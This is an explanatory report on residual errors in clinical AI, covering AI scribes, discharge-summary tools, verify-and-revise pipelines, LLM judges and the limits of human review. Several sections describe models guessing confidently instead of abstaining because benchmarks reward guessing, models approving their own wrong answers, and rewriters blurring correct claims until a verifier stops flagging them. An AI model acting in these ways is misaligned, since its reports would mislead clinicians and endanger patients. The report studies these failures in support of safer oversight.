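# Residual errors in clinical AI and where expert human review must remain after automated checks

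## What is a residual error, and what stands between a clinical AI's mistake and the patient?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do part of the work of health care. It reads scans, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis and answers questions about treatment guidelines. Increasingly, large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting the next likely word, also draft hospital discharge summaries, replies to patients and consultation notes. England's health service uses 27 different "AI scribes", tools that listen to a consultation and write the note, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

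Clinical AI systems make mistakes, some of them hard to spot. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research into health care quality, says that LLMs produce false statements, known as hallucinations, because they learn to choose plausible words and nothing in that process verifies facts. Hospitals and manufacturers therefore add checks between the model and the patient. Software does most of the early checks, and a clinician usually does the last. A residual error is one that remains in the output after every automated check has run, so only a person can stop it from reaching the patient.

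### From draft to patient

A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, has built a prototype called Safe Summarisation that drafts these summaries. It describes the tool in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), in which the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, collects developers' accounts of their own tests. An LLM first copies word-for-word quotations from the ward notes, and further LLM calls then turn them into a summary with four sections.

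Several automated checks follow. An automated check is any software step that tests an output before a person sees it or it takes effect. A string match, which compares characters, confirms that each quotation occurs in the notes. The LLM criticises and corrects its own work. A separate LLM call then reads the result and lists points for the user to check. The clinician sees the summary, the list and the original notes together, and accepts each section, sends it for editing or sends it to be rewritten from scratch.

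A hypothetical patient arrives in hospital taking 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day. On the fourth day, a doctor halves the dose because the patient's kidney function has worsened. The model's draft quotes the admission note and gives the discharge dose as 5 mg. The string match passes the quotation because those words are in the notes. The critic LLM may detect that the notes give two doses and add this to its list. If it does not, the wrong dose is a residual error, and the clinician can find it only by reading back through the notes. If the clinician accepts the section, the wrong dose reaches the family doctor, the pharmacist and the patient, who is then at risk of serious bleeding. Any of them might still question the dose, though none has been asked to check it.

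A reviewer can spot an error and still fail to correct it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but Annie, an AI tool that summarises incoming documents for family practices, had produced a record of chest pain, likely angina, type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses. It had also placed the sender at a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A person at the practice reviewed every document. According to an NHS representative, that person noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. A nurse queried the diagnosis when the man had a routine blood test.

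Patients also serve as an unplanned last check in other settings. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from Healthwatch, England's statutory patient watchdog, includes accounts of patients who noticed scribe errors that a professional had missed. The accounts came from 44 people who chose to write in, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Healthwatch adds that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes.

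Safety researchers often picture such a chain as slices of Swiss cheese, an image that *Patient safety in dentistry* credits to James Reason in 1990. Each slice is a defence, each hole is a weakness, and harm follows when the holes line up. The model explains why a hospital wants more than one layer, but it is less helpful about what happens between layers. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication safety, objects that the model does not account for feedback or for risks specific to AI.

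### Counting errors

Counting errors requires a reference standard, which defines the correct output. In medicine, this is often the consensus of experts, who do not always agree. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of clinicians whether they would trust 292 unedited summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Both clinicians trusted 249 of the summaries, both rejected 9, and they split over the other 34. The failure rate is therefore 3.1% if both clinicians must reject a summary and 14.7% if one rejection is enough. The raters, who did not know which summaries the model had written, also withheld full trust from 13 of the 292 written by physicians.

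For some patients, there is no reference standard to show whether the software was wrong. The makers of Eye2Gene, a tool that predicts the genetic cause of inherited eye disease from retinal scans, state in the MHRA collection that genetic testing is inconclusive in over 40% of these cases.

Many errors are harmless. An error is consequential if it could change a patient's diagnosis, treatment or follow-up. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot in which Taylor and colleagues examined 356 notes by AI scribes. About 18% of the notes left something out and 11.5% contained a hallucination, but 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found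 six omissions. Physicians who wrote their notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that the items mattered little. The only invented detail in the 50 drafts, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, was more serious.

TORTUS, a British company that makes an AI scribe, uses three questions to assess the consequences of an error. Its software picks out every passage in a note that neither the transcript nor the clinician's own added text supports. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, then assesses whether the passage would alter a diagnosis, alter a medication or affect clinical decisions in some other way. In TORTUS's tests on 580 real consultations, reported in the MHRA collection, 39% of notes had at least one such passage with the company's safety filters off, and 20% with them on. With the filters off, these passages made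 up an average of 2.9% of a note. The 39% and 2.9% figures describe the same notes, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts documents or statements. The three questions also miss omissions, which leave no passage to judge.

Sensitivity and the number of false alarms describe how well a check or a reviewer works. Sensitivity is the share of real errors found, and a false alarm is a warning about a correct output. Making a check more sensitive usually produces more false alarms. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A hospital that wants to send only the doubtful cases to a clinician needs good calibration, because a badly calibrated system can attach high confidence to its mistakes.

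### The arithmetic of two layers

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's model writes 10,000 drafts, and 500 of them contain a consequential error. That 5% rate is close to the 5.3% in Taylor and colleagues' pilot. Automated checks catch 80% of the errors and leave 100. A clinician then reads every draft, catches 60% of the remaining errors and leaves 40.

| Stage | Share of remaining errors caught | Errors left | Share of all drafts |
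|---|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | – | 500 | 5% |
| After automated checks | 80% | 100 | 1% |
| After human review | 60% | 40 | 0.4% |

The calculation multiplies the number of drafts by the model's error rate and by the share of errors that each layer misses: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 40. If the checks also raise a false alarm on 5% of the 9,500 sound drafts, they produce 475 false warnings alongside 400 true ones. The clinician reads about a hundred drafts for every residual error.

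Multiplying in this way assumes that each layer misses errors independently of the others, so that a clinician is as likely to catch an error the software missed as any other error. This is often untrue, because errors that are hard for one layer to catch may also be hard for the next. If the 60% came from a trial in which clinicians saw all 500 faulty drafts and caught 300, those 300 might all be among the 400 that the software catches anyway. Review would then add nothing, and 100 errors would reach patients. Or the 300 might include all 100 that the software misses, in which case no errors would reach patients. Sensitivities of 80% and 60% are therefore compatible with any number from 0 to 100, and the figure of 40 depends on assuming independence. A hospital needs to know how many errors its clinicians catch among outputs that have already passed the checks, which can't be learned from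 a trial on raw model output.

Two layers of software can also share a weakness. When NHS England put an unfamiliar disease into its test notes, neither the LLM that wrote the summaries nor the LLM that judged them detected the change.

The sum also holds only if whoever catches an error corrects it and no correction creates a new one. The London practice did not meet the first condition. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested a system that did not meet the second. GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease, and a smaller model compared each claim with the guidelines and sent faulty answers back for revision. The revisions introduced 35% of the genuine errors in the final answers.

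### Reading every case or auditing a sample

The clinician in the example carries out case-by-case review, checking each output before it takes effect. A written rule does not guarantee this review. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the province's purchase of AI scribes for doctors. In tests with two simulated consultations, 12 of the 20 approved products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but they did not have to confirm in the software that they had. Records of editing are only partial evidence of review. Wang and Wang point out that a low rate of edits may mean good drafts, superficial reading or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it.

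In a sample audit, a clinician reviews a chosen share of outputs, often after they have taken effect. TORTUS uses a sample audit alongside case-by-case review. Notes that score badly on its automatic quality measures go to a clinical administrator, who has up to 14 days to review them before the system deletes them. The audit can reveal that notes repeatedly get a certain drug name wrong, but it may come too late to help the patient whose note contained the error.

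Suppose the hospital audits a random 500 of the 10,000 drafts in the example, after human review has left 40 errors. The sample will contain two of those errors on average, and there is a 13% chance that it will contain none. Such an audit does almost nothing to prevent harm, but only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. A sample of suspicious notes should turn up more errors per hour of reading, but only the kinds that automatic measures already flag.

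### Three meanings of "error floor"

When a system's error rate stops falling, people say it has reached its error floor. Sometimes they mean a limit that no system could beat. For example, if the doctor in the apixaban case had changed the dose verbally and nobody had recorded the change, no program working from the notes could have got the dose right.

More often, the phrase refers to the lowest error rate that today's system reaches, which changes whenever the model or its checks improve. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) on 2,935 scenarios from the records of three US hospitals, with the same rule-based checks for both. They first let every output through, even when the checks could not repair it, with no clinician to take over. About 65% of the small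 model's outputs then broke a safety rule, compared with 2.4% of the large model's.

The checks also have a floor, an error rate below which they can no longer find errors. When Wu and colleagues allowed doubtful outputs to go to a clinician instead of the user, the large model's rate of rule-breaking fell to 0.0%. An emergency physician then read 30 of the outputs that had passed, without knowing the checks' results, and rated 5 as potentially harmful, including 2 as potentially catastrophic. All 5 were failures of clinical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result, that the rules did not test for. With only one reader and 30 outputs, the estimated rate of harmful output has a wide margin, from about 7% to 34%, but the true rate was plainly not zero.

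False alarms can hide errors too. If a better model cut the faulty drafts in the worked example from 500 to 50, the same checks would catch 40 of them among roughly 500 false alarms, and a further drop of ten errors would be too small to distinguish from noise. LLM judges add more noise. When NHS England ran one set of notes through its summariser and judge 500 times, the completeness scores varied widely. In *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026), 11 LLMs audited 50 discharge summaries against a list of 46 questions. The best model's agreement with clinicians was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

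Better checks lower this floor, so the measured error rate may rise even though the model has not changed. Better checks can also be the improvement a system needs most. Masimov and colleagues reduced genuine errors in final answers to 1.7%, and concluded that the verifier's reliability limited further reduction more than the quality of the model's answers did.

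## Why do some errors remain however good the model is?

A better model eliminates some errors. In 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3". Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats the mistake as a clear example of an error caused by a poor model.

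Clinical AI can make errors for several reasons. A patient's findings may fit two diseases, or the notes may leave out the fact needed to decide. Experts may disagree about the right answer, and some diseases are so rare that a model has hardly any examples to learn from. There is also a mathematical argument that language models are bound to state some falsehoods. More data or a better model would help with only some of these problems.

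### Findings that fit two diseases

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical symptoms, scans and blood results. Disease A is the cause in 900 of them and disease B in the other 100. A program that sees only these findings cannot tell the patients apart. Its best policy is to answer A every time, which makes it wrong for 100 patients, or 10%. If it instead answered B at random for one patient in ten, it would be wrong 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9).

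The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any rule can reach with the information it has. For each set of findings, the best rule picks the most probable diagnosis, and its chance of error is one minus that diagnosis's probability. The Bayes error is the average of those chances over all patients. If one patient in five has ambiguous findings that leave a 10% chance of error, and the diagnosis is certain for everyone else, the Bayes error is 2%.

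If a patient's findings fit both disease A and disease B, and one in ten patients with those findings has B, more training data cannot show which disease this patient has. This uncertainty is called aleatoric because it comes from the case itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model's knowledge, such as how common B is among these patients. A model that has learned from 100 such patients might estimate the share with B anywhere from about 4% to 16%. With 10,000 patients, the range narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%. Halving the range takes four times as many patients, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. Enough data can make epistemic uncertainty as small as anyone likes, but the next patient will still have a one in ten chance of having disease B.

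More information about the patient can lower the Bayes error. Suppose a new blood test is positive in 80% of people with disease B and in 5% of people with disease A. Among the 1,000 patients, 80 with B and 45 with A test positive. A program that answers B after a positive test and A after a negative one is wrong about those 45 and about the 20 patients with B whom the test misses, so the Bayes error falls from 10% to 6.5%. Uncertainty is therefore aleatoric only relative to a given set of findings.

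A specialist who reads only these findings will also be wrong at least 10% of the time, so sending the case to one achieves little unless the specialist can order the test, examine the patient or ask a question. A model can still help by reporting the odds. If it diagnoses disease A with 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and misdiagnoses 100 patients, but a doctor who sees the 10% chance of disease B can decide whether that disease is dangerous enough to test for.

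### Facts missing from the record

Sometimes nobody has written down the deciding fact, as when a doctor changes a dose of apixaban verbally. For a program that works from the notes, the resulting error is again Bayes error, which a larger training set won't reduce. Zhu (2026) makes the same point in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* about software that learns to outline organs and tumours from a few example scans. Better methods preserve the evidence in the examples, but they cannot recover anatomy or clinical intent that the examples never contained.

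Unlike in the two-disease case, somebody may know the answer here. The patient, the prescribing doctor or another hospital could supply the dose in a minute. A better model could help by detecting the gap. If the notes record worsening kidney function but no change of dose, it could prompt a check that the dose is still right.

Medical imaging software can already accept a clinician's corrections and adapt to them. Zhu argues that it still lacks the ability to separate errors that a question to the clinician would fix from errors that no question would fix. Zhu offers an argument and a research plan, but no trial evidence. The argument does suggest that a reviewer's value depends heavily on access to the patient and to colleagues. A reviewer who has only the model's input can catch a misreading of the notes but cannot find out what the notes leave out.

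### Experts who disagree

When experts disagree, the reference standard is uncertain. In a study by Mehri and colleagues, pairs of clinicians judged GPT-4o's discharge summaries and agreed on 88% of them, but most of these were summaries that both clinicians trusted. They disagreed on 34 summaries and both rejected only 9. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement.

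This disagreement between clinicians limits how well anyone can measure a reviewer's accuracy. The two clinicians rejected an average of 26 summaries each, but only 9 in common. If one clinician's verdicts were the reference standard, a colleague of equal skill would find only about 35% of the rejected summaries. An AI reviewer with the same score would look poor, even though it did as well as a clinician.

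A flawed reference standard also distorts the measured error rate of a good model. Suppose experts set the reference standard for a yes-or-no diagnosis and are wrong in 5% of cases. A perfect model would then appear to be wrong 5% of the time. A model with a true error rate of 3% could have a measured rate anywhere from 2%, if the experts were also wrong in every case it got wrong, to 8%, if they were right in all of them. If the two sets of errors were independent, the measured rate would be 7.7%. Below a certain point, a falling measured error rate may only mean that the model has learned to repeat the experts' mistakes.

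Kalai and colleagues list errors in training data among the causes of false output, and adding more data of the same sort doesn't remove them. A larger panel of experts can average out lapses of attention, and a biopsy or the patient's later course can sometimes replace expert opinion. Neither helps when several answers are acceptable. Zhu notes that more than one outline of a tumour can remain plausible even on a good scan. A better model might make fewer real errors on such cases, but nobody could show that it did. Zhu recommends that software represent the disagreement or pass the case to an expert who can settle it.

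### Rare diseases and new populations

Rare diseases raise epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, but there are few patients to collect it from. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a set of one million patient records will contain about ten people who have it. Diagnosing all ten correctly is weak evidence that a model is reliable, because a model that misses 26% of cases would still get all ten right about 5% of the time. Collecting more records helps only to a point, since a country of ten million people has only about a hundred people with the disease.

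If the model got all ten patients wrong, its error rate across the million records would rise by only 0.001 percentage points. A hospital that watches only the usual summary figures, such as the overall error rate, would not notice.

A common disease can also look unfamiliar to the model. Scanners differ in magnetic field strength, X-ray dose and image processing, and Zhu warns that a change in any of these alters how the same tissue appears. Training on more records from the old hospital does little to help a model at a new one. Adding records from the new hospital helps, and so can making the model rely less on incidental features of the image. Language models can also go out of date, and Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, identify the rapid evolution of medical information as a particular difficulty for them.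 For example, a model trained last year has not seen a treatment guideline that changed last month.

These errors are especially problematic because the model's confidence becomes unreliable in the same cases. Developers calibrate confidence mostly on typical patients, and Zhu points out that calibration degrades when the patients or equipment change. Software can measure how unusual a case is, but that doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is. A system that refers every unusual-looking case to a clinician will therefore waste some of the clinician's time on easy cases and miss some confident mistakes in cases that look familiar.

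### The argument that language models must state falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often certain language models state falsehoods, even if every sentence in their training data is true. The proof covers arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

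If a model trains on a million documents that each state one fact, such as a person's birthday, and 200,000 of those facts appear in only one document, then the chance that the next document will state a fact the model has never seen is about 20%. This estimate, which uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, is the share of documents whose fact appears nowhere else. A model that faithfully imitates its training text will therefore devote about 20% of its output to unseen facts. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and every birthday has 364 wrong dates, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

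In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. In this proof, a model is "calibrated" if it produces statements about as often as they occur in real text. In the example, the last term is 0.7%, and if possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, a perfectly calibrated model would state falsehoods at least 19% of the time.

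Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied how often a model makes statements that are not in its training data. They proved that for a model that does this, more data alone cannot eliminate the false ones. Kalai and Vempala's bound had left open whether more data would be enough, because under weaker assumptions the bound fades as the training set grows.

The result covers less of medicine than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to misstate facts that appear many times in its training data, such as the standard dose of a common drug, or facts that follow a rule, such as sums. They also exempt errors that contradict a document the model has been given. A program that can check a summary against the ward notes can filter out the mistakes, so there is no clear statistical reason why they must remain. In practice the checking program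 may fail, as NHS England's LLM judge did with an unfamiliar disease, but that is a weakness of the present system and could be fixed. The proof applies most directly when a model answers from memory about something obscure, such as a drug reaction that appears in a single case report. Even then, nobody can calculate the minimum error rate for a real product. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is usually unknown.

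Most importantly, the bound concerns models that answer. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that can reply "I don't know", and concluded that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been trained to predict text and nothing else. They describe a trivial exception, a program that answers from a calculator and a database, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never states a falsehood. The bound does not apply to this program because it no longer imitates ordinary text, and hospitals do not need a program that does.

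### Why models guess, and how much they need to

Kalai and colleagues blame the way the industry scores its tests for models guessing when they could abstain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who tune their models to score well on these benchmarks end up training them to guess.

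The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical to match the penalties in general benchmarks to real harm, because harm varies so much between uses. A hospital that tests a tool for a single purpose could more easily set a penalty that reflects the harm an error would do.

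Hallucination rates varied widely between models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures them with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall in six fields, including health. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

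Knowledge alone doesn't explain the spread in rates. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, lower than almost all the leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, though accuracy rose only modestly.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) provides even better evidence, because it changed only the instructions and held the models' knowledge fixed. The three older OpenAI models it tested hallucinated on 30–50% of items. Instructions to abstain when unsure reduced this to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this part of the error floor is largely a design choice.

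In that experiment, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The same trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and giving correct ones appears among the newer models. The table gives shares of all questions, some calculated from Artificial Analysis' published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores (correct answers minus wrong ones).

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
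|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but it still guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly. If a hospital's questions resembled the benchmark's, replacing Fable with Argon would prevent ten wrong answers per hundred questions. It would also leave clinicians 41 more questions to handle, about 31 of which Fable would have answered correctly.

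## What do automated checks catch, and what do they leave behind?

Software can still stop some of the wrong answers a model gives when it should have declined. The simplest checks follow fixed rules, like the string match in NHS England's summariser. A verifier compares individual claims with a source, such as a guideline or a patient's record, and an LLM judge grades a whole output. All of these checks find real errors, but they also miss some and raise false alarms. If a system acts on their results without human review, it can turn a correct sentence into a wrong one.

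### Checking an answer claim by claim

Verifiers often work inside a pipeline known as verify-and-revise. Masimov and colleagues built one that answers cardiology questions in five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences. Its instructions tell it to be specific and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
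3. A search program finds the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each claim.
4. GPT-4.1 mini reads those passages and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the new answer goes back to step 2. The loop ends when the verifier refutes nothing, or after three rewrites.

For example, pacemakers record runs of fast beats in the upper chambers of the heart. The European guideline counts these as "atrial high-rate episodes" from 170 beats per minute, but an answer might give the threshold as 175. If the search finds the definition and the verifier compares the two numbers, the verifier refutes the claim and GPT-5.4 corrects the number to 170. In the study, two answers contained this mistake, and the verifier accepted both.

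Every step can fail. The split can separate a claim from the condition that made it true, and the search can return a passage about a different group of patients. The pipeline also rewrites only refuted claims, so a claim that the five passages neither support nor contradict stays in the answer.

### What the verifier flagged

Masimov and colleagues wrote 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Of these, 100 described a patient from a published case report and 60 asked for facts. They ran each question through the pipeline three times with each of four search methods, for a total of 1,920 runs. The verifier refuted 606 claims at the first check, and the researchers then compared all of them with the guidelines by hand.

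| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error that contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, with no contradiction in the guideline | 50 | 8% |
| Taken from a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Depending on the search method, 45% to 51% of the flags were real errors, so counting every flag as an error would have roughly doubled the total. The best method stored each recommendation separately and searched only the section of the guideline that the question came from. A hospital could use this method only if it could match each doctor's question to the right section.

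Many of the 284 flags were duplicates, and the researchers reduced them to 59 distinct errors. A single run caught 36–41% of these, and three runs together caught 71–80%. These ranges could understate the verifier's sensitivity, because GPT-5.4 wrote a fresh answer in each run and some of the errors a run didn't flag may not have been in its answer. They could also overstate it, because the 59 exclude any error that every run missed.

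A blind review gives a better idea of what the verifier missed. An internist read 100 claims that the verifier had labelled as supported, without seeing any verdicts, and found 5 wrong. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims to which a second LLM judge had objected. Three of those 11 were wrong (27.3%), compared with 2 of the other 89 (2.2%), so disagreement between judges is a useful cue for human review. Corrected for the uneven sampling, the estimated error rate among accepted claims was 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

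This rate implies that the pipeline missed about 450 errors among the 14,274 claims it accepted, compared with the 284 it caught. On these figures, the first check found about 39% of the errors in the claims it judged, though the interval runs from 23% to 75%.

### Corrections that cause errors

Rewriting fully fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors, but it also damaged correct text. The rewriter is told to fix claims that the verifier refutes, so when the verifier wrongly refutes a correct claim, the rewriter may introduce an error or make the claim vaguer until the verifier no longer refutes it. The verifier wrongly refuted 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors and made 17 vaguer.

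The final answers still contained 49 flagged errors. Corrections had introduced 17 of these (35%). The final answers also contained 27 flagged claims that had been correct from the start.

A more reliable verifier would prevent some of this damage. The second judge would not have raised 20 (45.5%) of the 44 flags that led to harmful corrections. Another option is to show each flag to a clinician without changing the text. Software then cannot introduce an error into a correct sentence, but the clinician has to deal with every false alarm, and more than half of the flags in this study were not real errors.

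### How many final answers were wrong?

Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error. This figure counts only errors in claims that the verifier was still flagging at the end, so an answer counted as clean if the verifier had accepted its wrong claim.

The blind review makes a rough correction possible. The pipeline accepted about 7.4 claims per answer (14,274 ÷ 1,920). If each has a 3.2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one unnoticed error is:

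1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 ≈ 21%

About one answer in five would therefore contain an error that the pipeline missed. Across the interval for the miss rate, that share ranges from 5% to 40%. These estimates assume that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption because a model that gets one threshold wrong may well get the next one wrong too. If missed errors always came in pairs, about 12% of answers would contain them.

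The estimate also assumes that accepted claims reach the final answer unchanged. That seems mostly safe. The verifier raised only 606 flags in 1,920 runs, so at least two-thirds of the answers had no flag at the first check and needed no rewriting.

The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that the pipeline reduces hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude". That conclusion is based on comparing 284 claims at the start with 32 answers at the end. If we count claims both times, flagged errors fell from 284 to 49. If we also add about 450 unnoticed errors to each figure, the total falls from roughly 735 to 500, or by about a third.

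Many of the missed errors may be harmless. A threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170 will often make no difference to treatment. Another of the five errors the internist found could matter more, because it misstated a treatment that doctors "should consider" as one that the guideline recommends outright. The study did not measure how many errors were consequential.

Two features of the study could have made these figures too high or too low. The verifier cost about a twentieth as much as GPT-5.4, and the whole project cost $52, so a hospital could afford a much better model. The reference standard also depended heavily on one internist, a co-author of the paper, who approved the questions, confirmed the real errors and carried out the blind review. Clinicians often disagree about such judgements, and one more wrong claim among the 89 undisputed ones would have raised the estimated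 miss rate by about a percentage point.

### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A model that checks its own work may repeat the reasoning that caused an error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models that answered questions about medical images. In a fresh conversation, each model was then given the image, the question and its own answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

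To test whether the models were equally lenient with all wrong answers, the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. If a model accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 78% of its own at the lower figure and about 93% at the higher.

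Even when the models reworked a question without seeing their first answer, they arrived at the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. After five rounds of self-correction based on the checker's verdicts, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval. Only 1.5–5.9% ended up correct.

Jin and colleagues then changed the checker's task. Their method finds a rival answer and identifies the visible detail that would distinguish the two. A fresh call to the model then looks for that detail without being given either answer, and what it finds decides the verdict. Compared with the best existing method that hides the answer, this reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points. All six models were small enough to run on a single computer, so the 71.0% figure may not apply to the leading models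 of late 2026.

A checker with new information can do much better, even if it is the same model. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied an assistant that answers surgical patients' questions at the Mayo Clinic. The assistant and the automated judge that checked its answers both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge also received a detailed decision procedure, the passages the assistant had used and a separate library of approved clinical guidance. It caught 322 of the 357 answers that physicians considered incorrect, or 90%. The physicians assessed the answers before the judge ran, so the 35 it missed already include any errors it overlooked because it shared a blind spot with the assistant.

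Using a different model does not guarantee independence. In the cardiology study, the second judge was GPT-5.4, which was stronger than the verifier but had also written the answers. It repeated 113 of the verifier's 235 mistaken refutations. It also refuted three of the five wrong claims that the internist found. Masimov and colleagues suggest that a pair of checkers could catch most residual errors, but the internist had read every claim the judges disagreed on and fewer than a third of those they agreed on. With the same correction for uneven sampling, about two-thirds of the missed errors are in claims that both models accepted.

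### Checkers that read only half the evidence

A check can also fail because the software ignores part of what it receives. Suppose an AI system states that a patient's heart is not enlarged and cites a reference article. The statement needs to agree with the patient's X-ray report, and the article needs to support the statement. A checker that reads only the article will give the same verdict whether the patient's heart is normal or enlarged.

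Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, found that a verifier can pass standard tests without using the patient's report, because the tests remove or replace the citation but leave the report unchanged. They trained some verifiers on examples that included statements contradicted by the report, and others without such examples. They set each verifier's cut-off so that it accepted 90% of sound statements. The verifiers trained without contradictions passed the standard tests but accepted an average of 83.0% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted, compared with 23.9% for the verifiers trained with them.

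General-purpose LLMs without special training had the opposite weakness. They mostly checked statements against the report, and accepted 83.0% of those that matched it but were not supported by their citation. The specially trained verifiers accepted 16.9% of these, but even the better verifiers let through nearly a quarter of the contradicted statements. A hospital that buys a verifier should ask which errors the supplier tested it on, because a good overall score can hide a failure to check the patient's record.

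### LLM judges compared with experts

A judge often works from a rubric, a list of points a good answer should make and faults it should avoid. Developers use rubrics mainly to compare models before release. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one medical error into each. Clinical reviewers read a sample of 117 altered answers, and in 80% of the reviews they decided the error could change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

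On all three benchmarks, the most common result was that the original and altered answers received the same score. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score. On HealthBench, a large benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the scores distinguished the two versions with a value of 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Rubrics worked best when they covered the exact fact that the error had changed, but nobody can list every possible error in advance.

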